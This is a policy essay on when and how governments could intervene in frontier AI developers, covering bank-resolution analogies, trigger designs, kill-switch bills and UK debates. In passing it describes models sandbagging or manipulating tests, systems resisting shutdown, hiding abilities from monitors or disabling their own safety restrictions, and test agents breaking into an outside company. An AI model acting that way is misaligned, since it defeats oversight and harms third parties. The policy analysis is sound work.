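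There is a good case for writing a plan even if nobody follows it. Scholars Zhang cites argue that writing one makes directors notice how complicated their company has become, and at least one large bank simplified its structure as a result. Zhang doubts that this effect lasts, since by the tenth year a bank is mostly editing the previous version.

The stronger defense of living wills is that they prepare a bank to give buyers the information they need. A buyer with one weekend to decide needs accurate records of the failing bank's loans and deposits, and will offer less without them. Hill has cut back the FDIC's requirements but still requires banks to be able to set up an online data room for bidders quickly. He also prefers testing a bank's capabilities to reviewing its written plans. A list of key employees in an old plan is much less useful than the ability to produce a correct list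 on the day the bank fails.

In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to remove more than half of the required content of banks' resolution plans and concentrate on operational information, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* (2026) reports that large banks could also pay lower deposit insurance fees if they showed that the FDIC would get fast access to their data and systems.

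SVB's failure doesn't settle whether planning works, because the bank had filed its first plan only the year before. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024) attributed weaknesses in the plans partly to a moratorium from 2018 to 2021 and to a shortage of staff to review them, as Gould's own speech acknowledges. The FDIC also lacked the people and technology to carry out resolutions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC not ready to handle regional bank failures* (2024). These findings support Gould's demand for a more capable FDIC, but they are poor evidence that planning is useless. Credit Suisse had planned much more thoroughly, and the obstacle there was that the authorities did not want to take the risk.

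### A receiver for failed AI companies

*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a policy proposal from the think tank New Consensus, applies these mechanisms to AI. New Consensus expects the AI boom to end in a crash and wants the public to own the companies that fail.

A council of officials from the Treasury and several regulators would first designate some companies as systemically important. It would consider their size, how far hospitals, banks, power companies or government agencies depended on them, and whether customers could switch providers. A designated company would pay into a resolution fund, which a tax on advanced chips and large training runs would also support. It would have to document its systems and put its code in escrow with an outside party, which would hold a copy for use if the company failed. The purpose is to keep the services that customers' software relies on running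 without interruption.

If a designated company was "failing or likely to fail", a new public receiver modeled on the FDIC would put it into conservatorship and run it. Managers would lose their jobs and shareholders their entire investment. The receiver could order the company not to delete its model weights, even if a contract or an internal shutdown policy required deletion. New Consensus worries that a bankruptcy court would otherwise sell the weights to the highest bidder, possibly a foreign government. The state would assume senior debts and price the assets by a formula that excludes hoped-for profits.

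A failed frontier lab would then become a public research institute modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. It would focus on safety research and give academic and non-profit researchers controlled access to its models. Failed data centers would become a public utility selling computing time. The change would be permanent, with no step-out.

The trigger is financial failure, defined much more vaguely than it is for banks. New Consensus gives no equivalent of the 2% capital ratio, so the receiver would have to judge what "likely to fail" means for a company that has lost money every year since it was founded. A lab inside a company as rich as Google might never meet the condition. Companies with more dangerous models would pay more into the fund, but the danger would not trigger receivership. A profitable developer of the hacking model would therefore keep control of it, as under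 Schneier and Nathan Sanders's plan.

### A lab that is solvent

A legislature could copy prompt corrective action by replacing the capital ratio with a test score and attaching a duty to each level. No developer would have to fail before the duties applied. But a bank's capital ratio is directly connected to the harm the trigger is meant to prevent, because once the capital is gone, further losses fall on depositors and the insurance fund. A score of nine break-ins out of ten doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm, because the damage depends on who gets the model and how well others have defended their networks. A bank also usually moves down the categories as its losses accumulate, although SVB did not. A developer could go from a harmless score to a dangerous one with a single new model, leaving no time for the milder steps.

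AI has no deposit insurer either. The FDIC's fund loses money when the agency acts late, and the agency can charge the industry for the loss. If the official in the imagined case acts late, the losses fall on the hospitals and companies that hackers break into. New Consensus's fund would pay for taking over a failed company, but not for those losses. A fund that also compensated victims would be closer to the bank model and would give its manager a reason to watch the test results.

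The largest difference is how much the owners lose. When the FDIC closes a bank that owes more than it owns, the shares are worth little or nothing. New Consensus relies on the same reasoning when it denies that its plan is expropriation. The argument fails for a developer whose new model has just passed a difficult test, because its shares may be worth more than ever. Its owners would have a strong claim to compensation, and the company could easily afford to litigate.

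Preparation carries over much better, because it does not depend on insolvency. Before any trigger, a developer could keep its technical documents current and show inspectors that it could hand over a working model, along with the names of the people able to run it. Hill's preference for testing over paperwork seems right here too, as a plan written for last year's model may be useless for this year's. Gould's objection would also apply, since officials could use the preparation duty to interfere in the company's ordinary work.

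Practice is harder to get. The FDIC learned its routine on thousands of small banks, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and officials have no reason to step in at a small developer whose model can't pass the hacking test. They could rehearse a transfer of weights, or gain experience by restricting access to one model at a time. They would still have no experience of a full takeover until the first one, which would probably happen during an emergency. The Swiss authorities, facing an emergency, abandoned a plan they had approved a year earlier.

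## Defining the trigger

AI has no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio, which gives regulators a number to act on, even if they often act late. Lawmakers and companies have instead tried five kinds of trigger, which differ in who first learns that the state may step in and how long before any harm they learn it.

| Trigger | What somebody measures | Who knows first | When | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
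| Training compute | Operations used in training | The developer | Before training begins | It misses efficient models and catches harmless ones |
| Company size | Revenue or spending | The company's accountants | Up to a year late | It misses a lab that sells little |
| Tested capability | Success at set tasks | Whoever runs the test, usually the developer | During or after training | It misses hidden abilities and can mistake memory for skill |
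| Incidents | Deaths, damage or loss of control | The developer or the victims | After the event | It comes too late, or the cause is in dispute |
| Official judgement | Whatever the official considers relevant | The official | Whenever the official decides | The official may yield to pressure or fear |

### Compute and company size

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose training compute as the trigger for their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced that September as S. 2938. The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for every system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer could not release such a system without taking part, and would have to hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Senator Marsha Blackburn has copied the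 program into a draft of a much broader AI law.

A compute threshold gives more warning than any other trigger. A hundred thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 29 days. A developer has to arrange that many chips well in advance, so it knows before training starts that the model will cross the threshold, and can tell the government. But compute is weak evidence of ability, so *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends it only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

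Developers also keep learning to get more out of each operation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, an independent AI evaluator, who thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, a model trained just under the limit will be more capable every year. Under S. 2938, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

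In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist suggests a different measure, perplexity (Pachocki, 2026). Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and perplexity measures how badly they predict it. Pachocki argues that developers should use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He proposes limits that no developer would cross until researchers had reached an agreed milestone in monitoring AI behavior. He expects new "transformative capabilities" at the next levels of perplexity but doesn't know what they will be.

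The measure itself has problems. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's software cuts text into more pieces than OpenAI's. If two models predict a word equally well, but one lab treats the word as two pieces and the other as one, the first model's average error per piece will be half as large, so it will look much better. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct. Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, objected that a developer could deliberately worsen a model's perplexity and lose almost nothing useful, and that a limit on perplexity doesn't account for anything a developer does to a model after its initial training.

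That later training matters a great deal. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared downloadable models that had the same perplexity. Their scores on a general index of capability still rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models. Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of the leading companies' models. If it is, a perplexity trigger would still go out of date, though more slowly than one based on compute.

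Company size is easier to check than any of these, because accountants already measure it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu drafted for the U.S. House, would cover a company only if it earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous calendar year. A lab that earned $450 million last year and released a dangerous model in January would be exempt for the rest of this year, however much it sold. A lab that gave its model away might never be covered. Revenue would be a poor reason to take over a lab, though it is a sensible way to decide which companies can afford the paperwork.

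Lieu's bill also covers only systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, this limit covers fewer systems. If prices halved, a model that took $120 million of computing to train would count as a $60 million model and fall outside the law, even though its capabilities had not changed. The homeland security secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, taking capabilities into account. This would at least allow corrections without a vote in Congress.

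### The companies' own thresholds

The most detailed capability thresholds are in policies that companies wrote for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve such policies, nine of which contain capability thresholds. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. California now requires its largest frontier developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds, but the companies still choose the thresholds.

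OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a "Critical" one could open up unprecedented ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them even during development. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

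In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply this definition to Astra, a model it was still developing. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. On September 1, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra also did well on that test, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then watched it break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer.

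OpenAI seems to have been careful, but no outsider controlled the timing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said the company had told the administration "voluntarily". A state that relied on a threshold like this one would need a right to hear about a worrying result straight away, even if the company was not yet sure of it.

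In the September announcement, OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company treats "Critical" as a reason for stronger protection, so a model can pass the threshold and still go on sale. A step-in right with the same threshold would let the state take control of a model that its developer considered safe. The developer might be right, because a capability test measures what a model can do without safeguards, while the risk also depends on the safeguards.

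Other industries set limits on the risk itself. For example, American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues think such limits would be the best trigger in principle, but they find estimates of AI risk far too unreliable for now. They would use acceptable levels of risk to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. This approach seems to suit step-in rights too, since a developer could argue indefinitely about whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1% or 0.1%.

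Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI systems trusted with enough access to carry out serious sabotage. The fourth, on automated research, is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has at least doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. None of the four covers hacking, although Anthropic held back Mythos because of its hacking ability.

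Anthropic uses "doubled speed" to mean two ordinary years' progress in one. If more computing power and better methods would normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubled progress would make it 81 times as effective. Anyone applying the threshold has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

In early November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it already had. She works at METR and based this on its report about the company, but she had no part in that report and saw only the public version. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative,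 and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If control of the company had depended on whether it had met the threshold, each side could have found experts to support its position.

Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. This flexibility may suit a company that is still learning, but a law needs a condition that a court can check.

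The companies can also rewrite the thresholds. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now presents its strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), just when Astra was approaching the Critical level. Both companies may have had good reasons, but if a statute adopted each developer's own thresholds, the developer could move the trigger whenever a model came near it.

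### How often a good test is wrong

Suppose 5% of the models a government tests are dangerous, and its test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 2,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test catches 90 of them. It also flags 95 of the 1,900 harmless ones. Of the 185 flagged models, 90, or about 49%, are dangerous. An official who took control of a developer after every positive result would be wrong slightly more often than right, even though the test sounds accurate.

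A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If the official gives the 185 flagged models another test of the same quality, it will confirm 81 of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirm about five of the others. About 94% of the models that both tests flag are dangerous, but she now misses 19 dangerous models instead of ten. If she instead acted when either test flagged a model, she would miss only one dangerous model in 100, but only about 35% of the flagged models would be dangerous.

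Whether the trigger should require one flag or two depends on the intervention that follows. One flag is enough to justify locking a server room or imposing a week's delay, but requiring two is more reasonable before taking a product away from its owners.

Real tests are rarely independent. OpenAI's second test of Astra addressed the main weakness of the first by using problems published after the model's training, so it couldn't have remembered the answers. But both tests work only if the model is trying. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI listed sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) among the abilities for which it was still developing evaluations. A model that recognized a test and held back could pass as harmless twice, and the second result would make the official more confident in the wrong answer.

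The 5% figure matters as much as the quality of the test. If officials first used compute to exclude small models, and half of the remaining ones were dangerous, a single positive result would be right about 95% of the time. This is a strong practical reason to combine the two triggers. But nobody knows what share of frontier models is dangerous, and too few come out each year to estimate it well.

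Luck also affects the result, particularly in a short test. The imagined law sets its threshold at nine successful break-ins out of ten. A model that succeeds 80% of the time in the long run has a 38% chance of meeting it. If the law required 90 successes out of 100, the same model would have less than a 1% chance. The extra attempts would cost little compared with a lawsuit over the result.

### How quickly thresholds age

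METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. S. 2938 would give the energy secretary 360 days to send Congress a first plan for permanent oversight. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. If the trend held, time horizons would double about 3.3 times in those 360 days, reaching more than 260 hours, or over six working weeks.

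The secretary would then have to update the plan at least once a year, and each edition could become as outdated as the first. Time horizons could grow by a factor of about 1.8 in the 90 days in Lieu's bill, which is still a large change for a regulatory definition.

A hacking test written today may no longer be useful in a year. Once every new model passes, the result can't show which of them the state should focus on. A perfect score, like Astra's, doesn't show how much more the model could do. Defenders also improve, so a model that can break into last year's practice network may be harmless against this year's real ones. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers addresses part of this problem. It calls for developers to define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached. An American law could require its testers to do the same, so that there would always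 be another threshold ahead.

Another option is to compare models with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Human ability changes slowly, so such a threshold would last, but it would be much harder to test than success against one network.

A legislature could write the purpose of a threshold into the statute and let a technical agency replace the test every few months. This would be much faster than a joint resolution, but it would also let the agency adjust the test just enough to cover a particular company. Requiring the agency to give advance notice of each change and publish an explanation would reduce that risk but slow the process somewhat.

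### Incidents

An incident trigger avoids most of these problems because it relies on something that has already happened. Lieu's bill counts an AI system's unintended conduct as a "covered incident" if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. An event also counts, even if nobody is hurt, when the system interferes with a lawful order to shut it down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, or escapes control in some other way, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission or gaining access to its own weights.

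The company must report an incident within 15 days of learning about it, which is a long time if the system is still running. The company also can't report what it hasn't noticed, and probably nobody would notice a covered incident in which a system successfully hid an ability from its monitors.

The bill exempts anything that happens during "structured testing". That makes sense, because developers should be free to provoke bad behavior in a laboratory. But in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was not part of the test. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the exemption applied, and a government lawyer could reply that the test ended when the agents left it. Congress could settle this by adding one sentence that limits the exemption to events that stay inside the test environment.

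S. 2938 defines an incident far more broadly. Its definition includes a system behaving contrary to its instructions or operating beyond its intended scope, as well as significant damage to "healthy labor markets". This breadth does little harm in the bill, where the definition only guides what the government studies. But the definition would be useless as a trigger for taking over a company, because almost any chatbot has ignored an instruction and every developer would have met the definition many times.

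Deaths and damage would usually make the strongest public case for stepping in, but they come too late for the official in the imagined case, who wants to keep a hacking model away from criminals before they use it. If a hospital's network fails after criminals attack it using three AI models and some stolen passwords, investigators may also need months to decide whether any one model caused $100 million of damage. Events that don't require victims are more useful as early warnings, if the company's monitoring is good enough to catch them.

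### Rules and judgement

S. 2938 leaves its most serious condition to judgement. The testing program would have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", if superintelligence "seems likely to arise". The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long periods toward broad goals and match or exceed people at most mental tasks. The AI must also have the potential to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A system that someone could easily modify to do all this would also count.

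S. 2938 comes closest of the bills to tying state ownership to a capability, but it doesn't specify who decides whether superintelligence seems likely, how likely it must be, or what evidence would be enough. The finding wouldn't give anyone control of a company, because the department would only offer options, and Congress would have to pass another law to use them. Like Sanders's bill, S. 2938 will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first.

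But an official who can use judgement can respond to dangers that the listed tests don't cover. Pachocki wrote that he did not know which capabilities would come next, and that developers might not be testing for them today. An official who could act only on the tests in the statute could not respond to a new kind of danger until Congress added a test for it.

Even triggers that look objective usually involve some judgement. Under Lieu's bill, the homeland security secretary can give orders only after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that an incident has occurred, and even then doesn't have to. A threshold that only permits action protects a company from an official who wants to step in without evidence, but it doesn't stop an official who has the evidence from waiting.

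Congress made some of the bank regulators' duties automatic to stop regulators from delaying action. The temptation to delay would probably be stronger with AI, because taking a popular model away from its users would anger millions of people and the developer could warn that slowing its work would benefit China. An automatic rule would spare officials that argument. It would also let investors judge in advance what a model near the threshold was worth.

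But an automatic rule repeats every error of its test. With the figures above, about half of all positive results would lead the state to take over a harmless model. The rule also ignores whether the developer has already secured the weights or software firms have already fixed the flaws. Koessler and colleagues want even a risk threshold to be only one consideration among several in such decisions.

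A law could make the first response automatic and leave the rest to an official. After a positive test, the developer would be barred from releasing the model or moving its weights for, say, 30 days. Independent testers would repeat the test during that period, and the official would have to either step in or publish her reasons for not stepping in. OpenAI took 25 days to reach a conclusion after its August warning about Astra, so 30 days is short but plausible. A false alarm would cost the developer a month's sales of one model. The official would keep her discretion over whether to step in, which is the most important decision, but she could no longer avoid making it by saying nothing.

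### Triggers that change what they measure

Some triggers fail because people know about them. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010), by Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott, shows how this can happen with market prices. A bank's share price is useful to regulators because traders often notice trouble first, but the price also reflects what traders expect the regulator to do.

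If a regulator decides whether to intervene by looking at a share price, there may be no price consistent with what it does at that price. Suppose a badly run bank's shares are worth $40 each if the regulator leaves it alone and $60 if the regulator replaces the managers, which it does whenever the price is below $50. At $40, traders expect the regulator to step in, so they will pay $60. At $60, however, the regulator stays away, so each share is worth only $40.

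The regulator could try to allow for this by treating a price of $60 as suspicious, but a healthy bank whose shares are worth $60 without help would have the same price. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott found that the regulator can solve the problem only if its own information is good enough, in this case to tell a $40 bank from a $60 one. Market prices can therefore supplement inspections but not replace them.

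In that example the regulator's action helps shareholders, but a takeover without compensation would hurt them. If investors feared that the state would seize a sound AI company once its share price fell far enough, they might sell for that reason alone and push the price below the trigger. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would have the state wait until investors reject the labs, so a law based on their plan would need a measure of failure that the plan itself couldn't cause.

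AI tests mostly avoid this problem. If the developer runs the test honestly and the model does its best, the model breaks into the practice network just as often whether or not an official will act on the result. Honest traders can make a price misleading just by predicting the regulator correctly, but a test score becomes misleading only if somebody interferes with it or the model behaves differently under test. Developers would have a motive to keep scores down, and Anthropic's policy allows for the possibility that AI will increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. The remedy is similar in both cases, because the state needs information from someone other than the party it is watching. S. 2938 would provide some through government testing and blind evaluations by outsiders.

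Forecasts are much more like prices, because they depend on what the state is expected to do. A law might require the state to nationalize the leading labs if a panel of experts thinks superintelligence is likely to arise within two years. If the experts believe that nationalization would prevent it, their honest answer is that superintelligence is unlikely. The state then does nothing, and the answer is wrong. The words "seems likely to arise" in S. 2938 would have this problem if Congress made them a trigger. Congress could avoid it by asking how likely superintelligence would be if the state did not step in, although nobody could check the answer once the state had stepped in.

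## The steps between reporting and takeover

An escalation ladder is an ordered set of state powers, from requiring reports to taking over a developer, each with its own trigger. It defines what officials may do once a model has crossed a threshold. No country is known to have a complete ladder for AI, but US law already contains a few of the steps, and politicians, companies and campaigners have proposed others.

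President Trump's executive order of June 2026 covers testing. Two bills in the House of Representatives cover other steps: the FRONTIER Act covers reporting, and Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act covers shutdown. Three blueprints for a federal law go into more detail on what should happen before a release. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June 2026. The third, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, is by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that also supports Lieu's bill.

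| Step | Where the power comes from | Who decides | Review | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Laws in three states; FRONTIER Act (bill) | The legislature | A court, if the state seeks a fine | It is a standing duty |
| Testing before release | June 2026 executive order (in force, voluntary); OpenAI's blueprint (proposal) | The developer under the order; Congress under the blueprint | None | The test or the time limit ends |
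| Blocking a release | Anthropic's framework and ARI's blueprint (proposals); export controls (in force, indirect) | An agency, sometimes only through a court | A court, but very little for export controls | The developer corrects the fault, the order lapses or officials lift the control |
| Slowing or shutting down a model | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The homeland security secretary | The secretary, then a federal appeals court | No rule |
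| Directing the use of capacity | Defense Production Act (in force) | The president or a department | Federal courts | The company fills the order |
| Appointing a manager | No source for a solvent developer | – | – | – |
| Taking ownership | No source with a capability trigger | – | – | – |

### Reporting and testing

California, New York and Illinois already require reports from frontier developers. In California, a developer must normally tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The FRONTIER Act would add federal requirements for audits and transparency reports, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The version introduced in July would also stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind. On November 19 one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revision that would let stricter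 state laws stand. The text of that revision had not yet appeared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Federal testing depends on the June executive order. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a new model for 30 days before release, and officials test it against classified benchmarks. The order rejects any licensing requirement, so The Cairo Review describes the result as "state access without formal state control". But developers may not feel free to refuse. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now think officials expect early access, and ARI claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". An executive order is also a weak basis for a series of escalating steps, because a president can cancel it in a day. In January 2025, Trump cancelled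 President Biden's order on AI, which had required developers to share safety-test results.

OpenAI wants Congress to require testing of the most capable models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would do the testing once it had enough staff and computers. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

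In the imagined case, CAISI would find that the model breaks into the practice network nine times out of ten, and would recommend offering it only to trusted users. The developer could publish that finding alongside an explanation of why it was selling the model to everybody. Embarrassment would stop some companies from doing this, but OpenAI's plan gives the official no further step to take if the developer goes ahead.

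The deadline rule is the weaker part of the plan. A model could go untested just because CAISI was short of staff, which is most likely when several developers release models in the same month. But if no developer could release a model until CAISI had finished, an understaffed agency could hold up a product indefinitely. Congress could allow one short extension, but only if CAISI already had a worrying preliminary result.

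### Blocking a release

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for giving the government legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases, going beyond both current law and the bills then in Congress. The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

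Under the main enforcement option the framework offers legislators, an agency could act against a developer that failed to publish a required report, hired an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It would also be a violation if the developer's or the evaluator's risk assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working. The agency could seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use.

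Anthropic also suggests ways to restrain the agency. Legislators could require it to seek these remedies in court instead of imposing them itself, perhaps letting it issue temporary emergency orders that would expire unless a court upheld them. They could also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. Suppose the developer and its evaluator both consider the hacking model safe, but the agency's own staff have watched it break into a copy of a hospital network. Under that restriction, the agency could do nothing unless it found fault with the reports or the evaluator. The developer would normally choose the evaluator, and Anthropic worries about "evaluator shopping". It suggests that the government could assign highly rated evaluators at random in high-stakes cases.

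The restriction seems to go too far. It prevents an official who dislikes a company from blocking its product merely by declaring it dangerous, but requiring the agency to publish its test and defend it in court would be enough of a check. The agency could then still act on what its staff had seen.

Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress, the one that Ackerman attacked. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. A high score on a hacking test shows that a model could do serious harm, but not that anybody is about to use it for harm, so the imagined official would probably lose. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws.

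### An order under the AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on July 23. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. If it lapses, he will be well placed to try again, because Democrats will then have the House majority and have elected him to their fourth-ranking post there.

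The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a system or cut off its users, and would let the government order them to use it. If an AI agent already on sale were working for a power company and switched off one of its own safety restrictions without permission, that would be a covered incident even if it did no damage.

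The homeland security secretary, working through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, consults two other senior officials and determines that an incident has occurred. The AI company has no right to a hearing at this point. At noon the secretary issues an order, which must be proportionate to how serious and immediate the incident is. The order might suspend only the power company's account or shut down the agent for every customer.

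The AI company must obey the order as soon as practicable. It must also preserve the model weights and the system's activity records, warn users who will lose access, and confirm to the secretary that it has complied. The department then checks that it has, sending inspectors if necessary, and the secretary reports to Congress.

The company has until noon on Wednesday, 48 hours after the order, to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime. If the company petitions at the last moment, the secretary has until the following Monday to answer, and the petition counts as refused if the secretary doesn't. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

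It also sets no end date for the order, so the agent could stay offline until the secretary lifted it or the court intervened, even if the company had fixed the fault on Tuesday. By contrast, a hospital authority that steps in has to give the expected duration in its first notice.

ARI's blueprint has a much better way to end an emergency order. Under the blueprint, the secretary's order would also take effect immediately, but it would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it and submitted substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order would continue while the court considered the case, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. Lieu's bill would instead require the company to go to court to end the order.

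### What a company would pay to disobey

A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For other violations, such as having no working way to shut its system down, the maximum is $2 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in May, as Lichtenberg reported, was approaching $47 billion a year, or nearly $129 million a day, which is more than six times the larger fine. If an order stopped all of Anthropic's sales, the company would collect far more by ignoring it than it could lose in fines.

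This comparison makes the bill look weaker than it is. Most orders would cover one system, and the fine would exceed the revenue from any system earning less than $7.3 billion a year. Running a model is also expensive, so the company's profit from disobeying would be smaller than its revenue from the system. The secretary can also ask the attorney general to sue, and a judge could then order the company to comply and punish it for contempt if it refused. But the lawsuit would take time, and the secretary has to offer the company a hearing before imposing a fine.

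Anthropic's framework would tie penalties to a company's worldwide annual revenue but doesn't specify a percentage. At May's revenue rate, a 1% fine would be about $470 million. A company would have to defy an order under Lieu's bill for more than 23 days to owe that much.

### The incidents behind the bill

In the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors present the bill as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of an export law in June against two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. The bill's text would not clearly have covered either event.

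The exemption for structured testing is one obstacle in the Hugging Face case. The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to outsiders, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began with a model OpenAI had not released. An unreleased model earns nothing, so the bill's revenue test is a problem too. The secretary could argue that the model belonged to the same technology as OpenAI's existing products, but Congress could easily settle the question by covering internal use, as ARI would.

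The problem with the Anthropic models is more basic, because the danger was what the models could do, and the emergency power applies only after an incident. The bill does mention milder measures for a "credible risk" of an incident, such as slowing a model or disabling one of its abilities, but only as something the secretary must consider when writing the rules on what companies have to be able to do. The imagined official, who has a test result but no incident, could not issue an order.

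### A switch in Britain

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, has proposed a similar power in Britain. His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which 11 other MPs supported, would let a minister shut down a data center or AI system that posed a "catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life. TechRound reports that operators would get notice where possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court. They would also have to take part in emergency exercises, which would give officials some of the practice that the FDIC gets from closing small banks. Unlike Lieu's bill, the amendment has an exit rule, which would let a data center reopen once it had monitoring and other protective measures in place.

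An off switch for a data centre can work even when the AI company is abroad or refuses to cooperate, because somebody in Britain controls the power supply. But it is crude, because it would also shut down anything else in the building, which may include a hospital's records or a bank's payment system. Cloud companies can often be more precise by closing one customer's account. According to the Cairo Review, they may emerge as "quasi-regulators" of AI, because developers depend on a handful of them to train, run and monitor their models.

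In early September, ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords were calling for emergency shutdown powers. The government rejected the call on September 11, and the Cabinet Office said the government "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). The government reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people elsewhere could still use it or build another, according to Slashdot's summary, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

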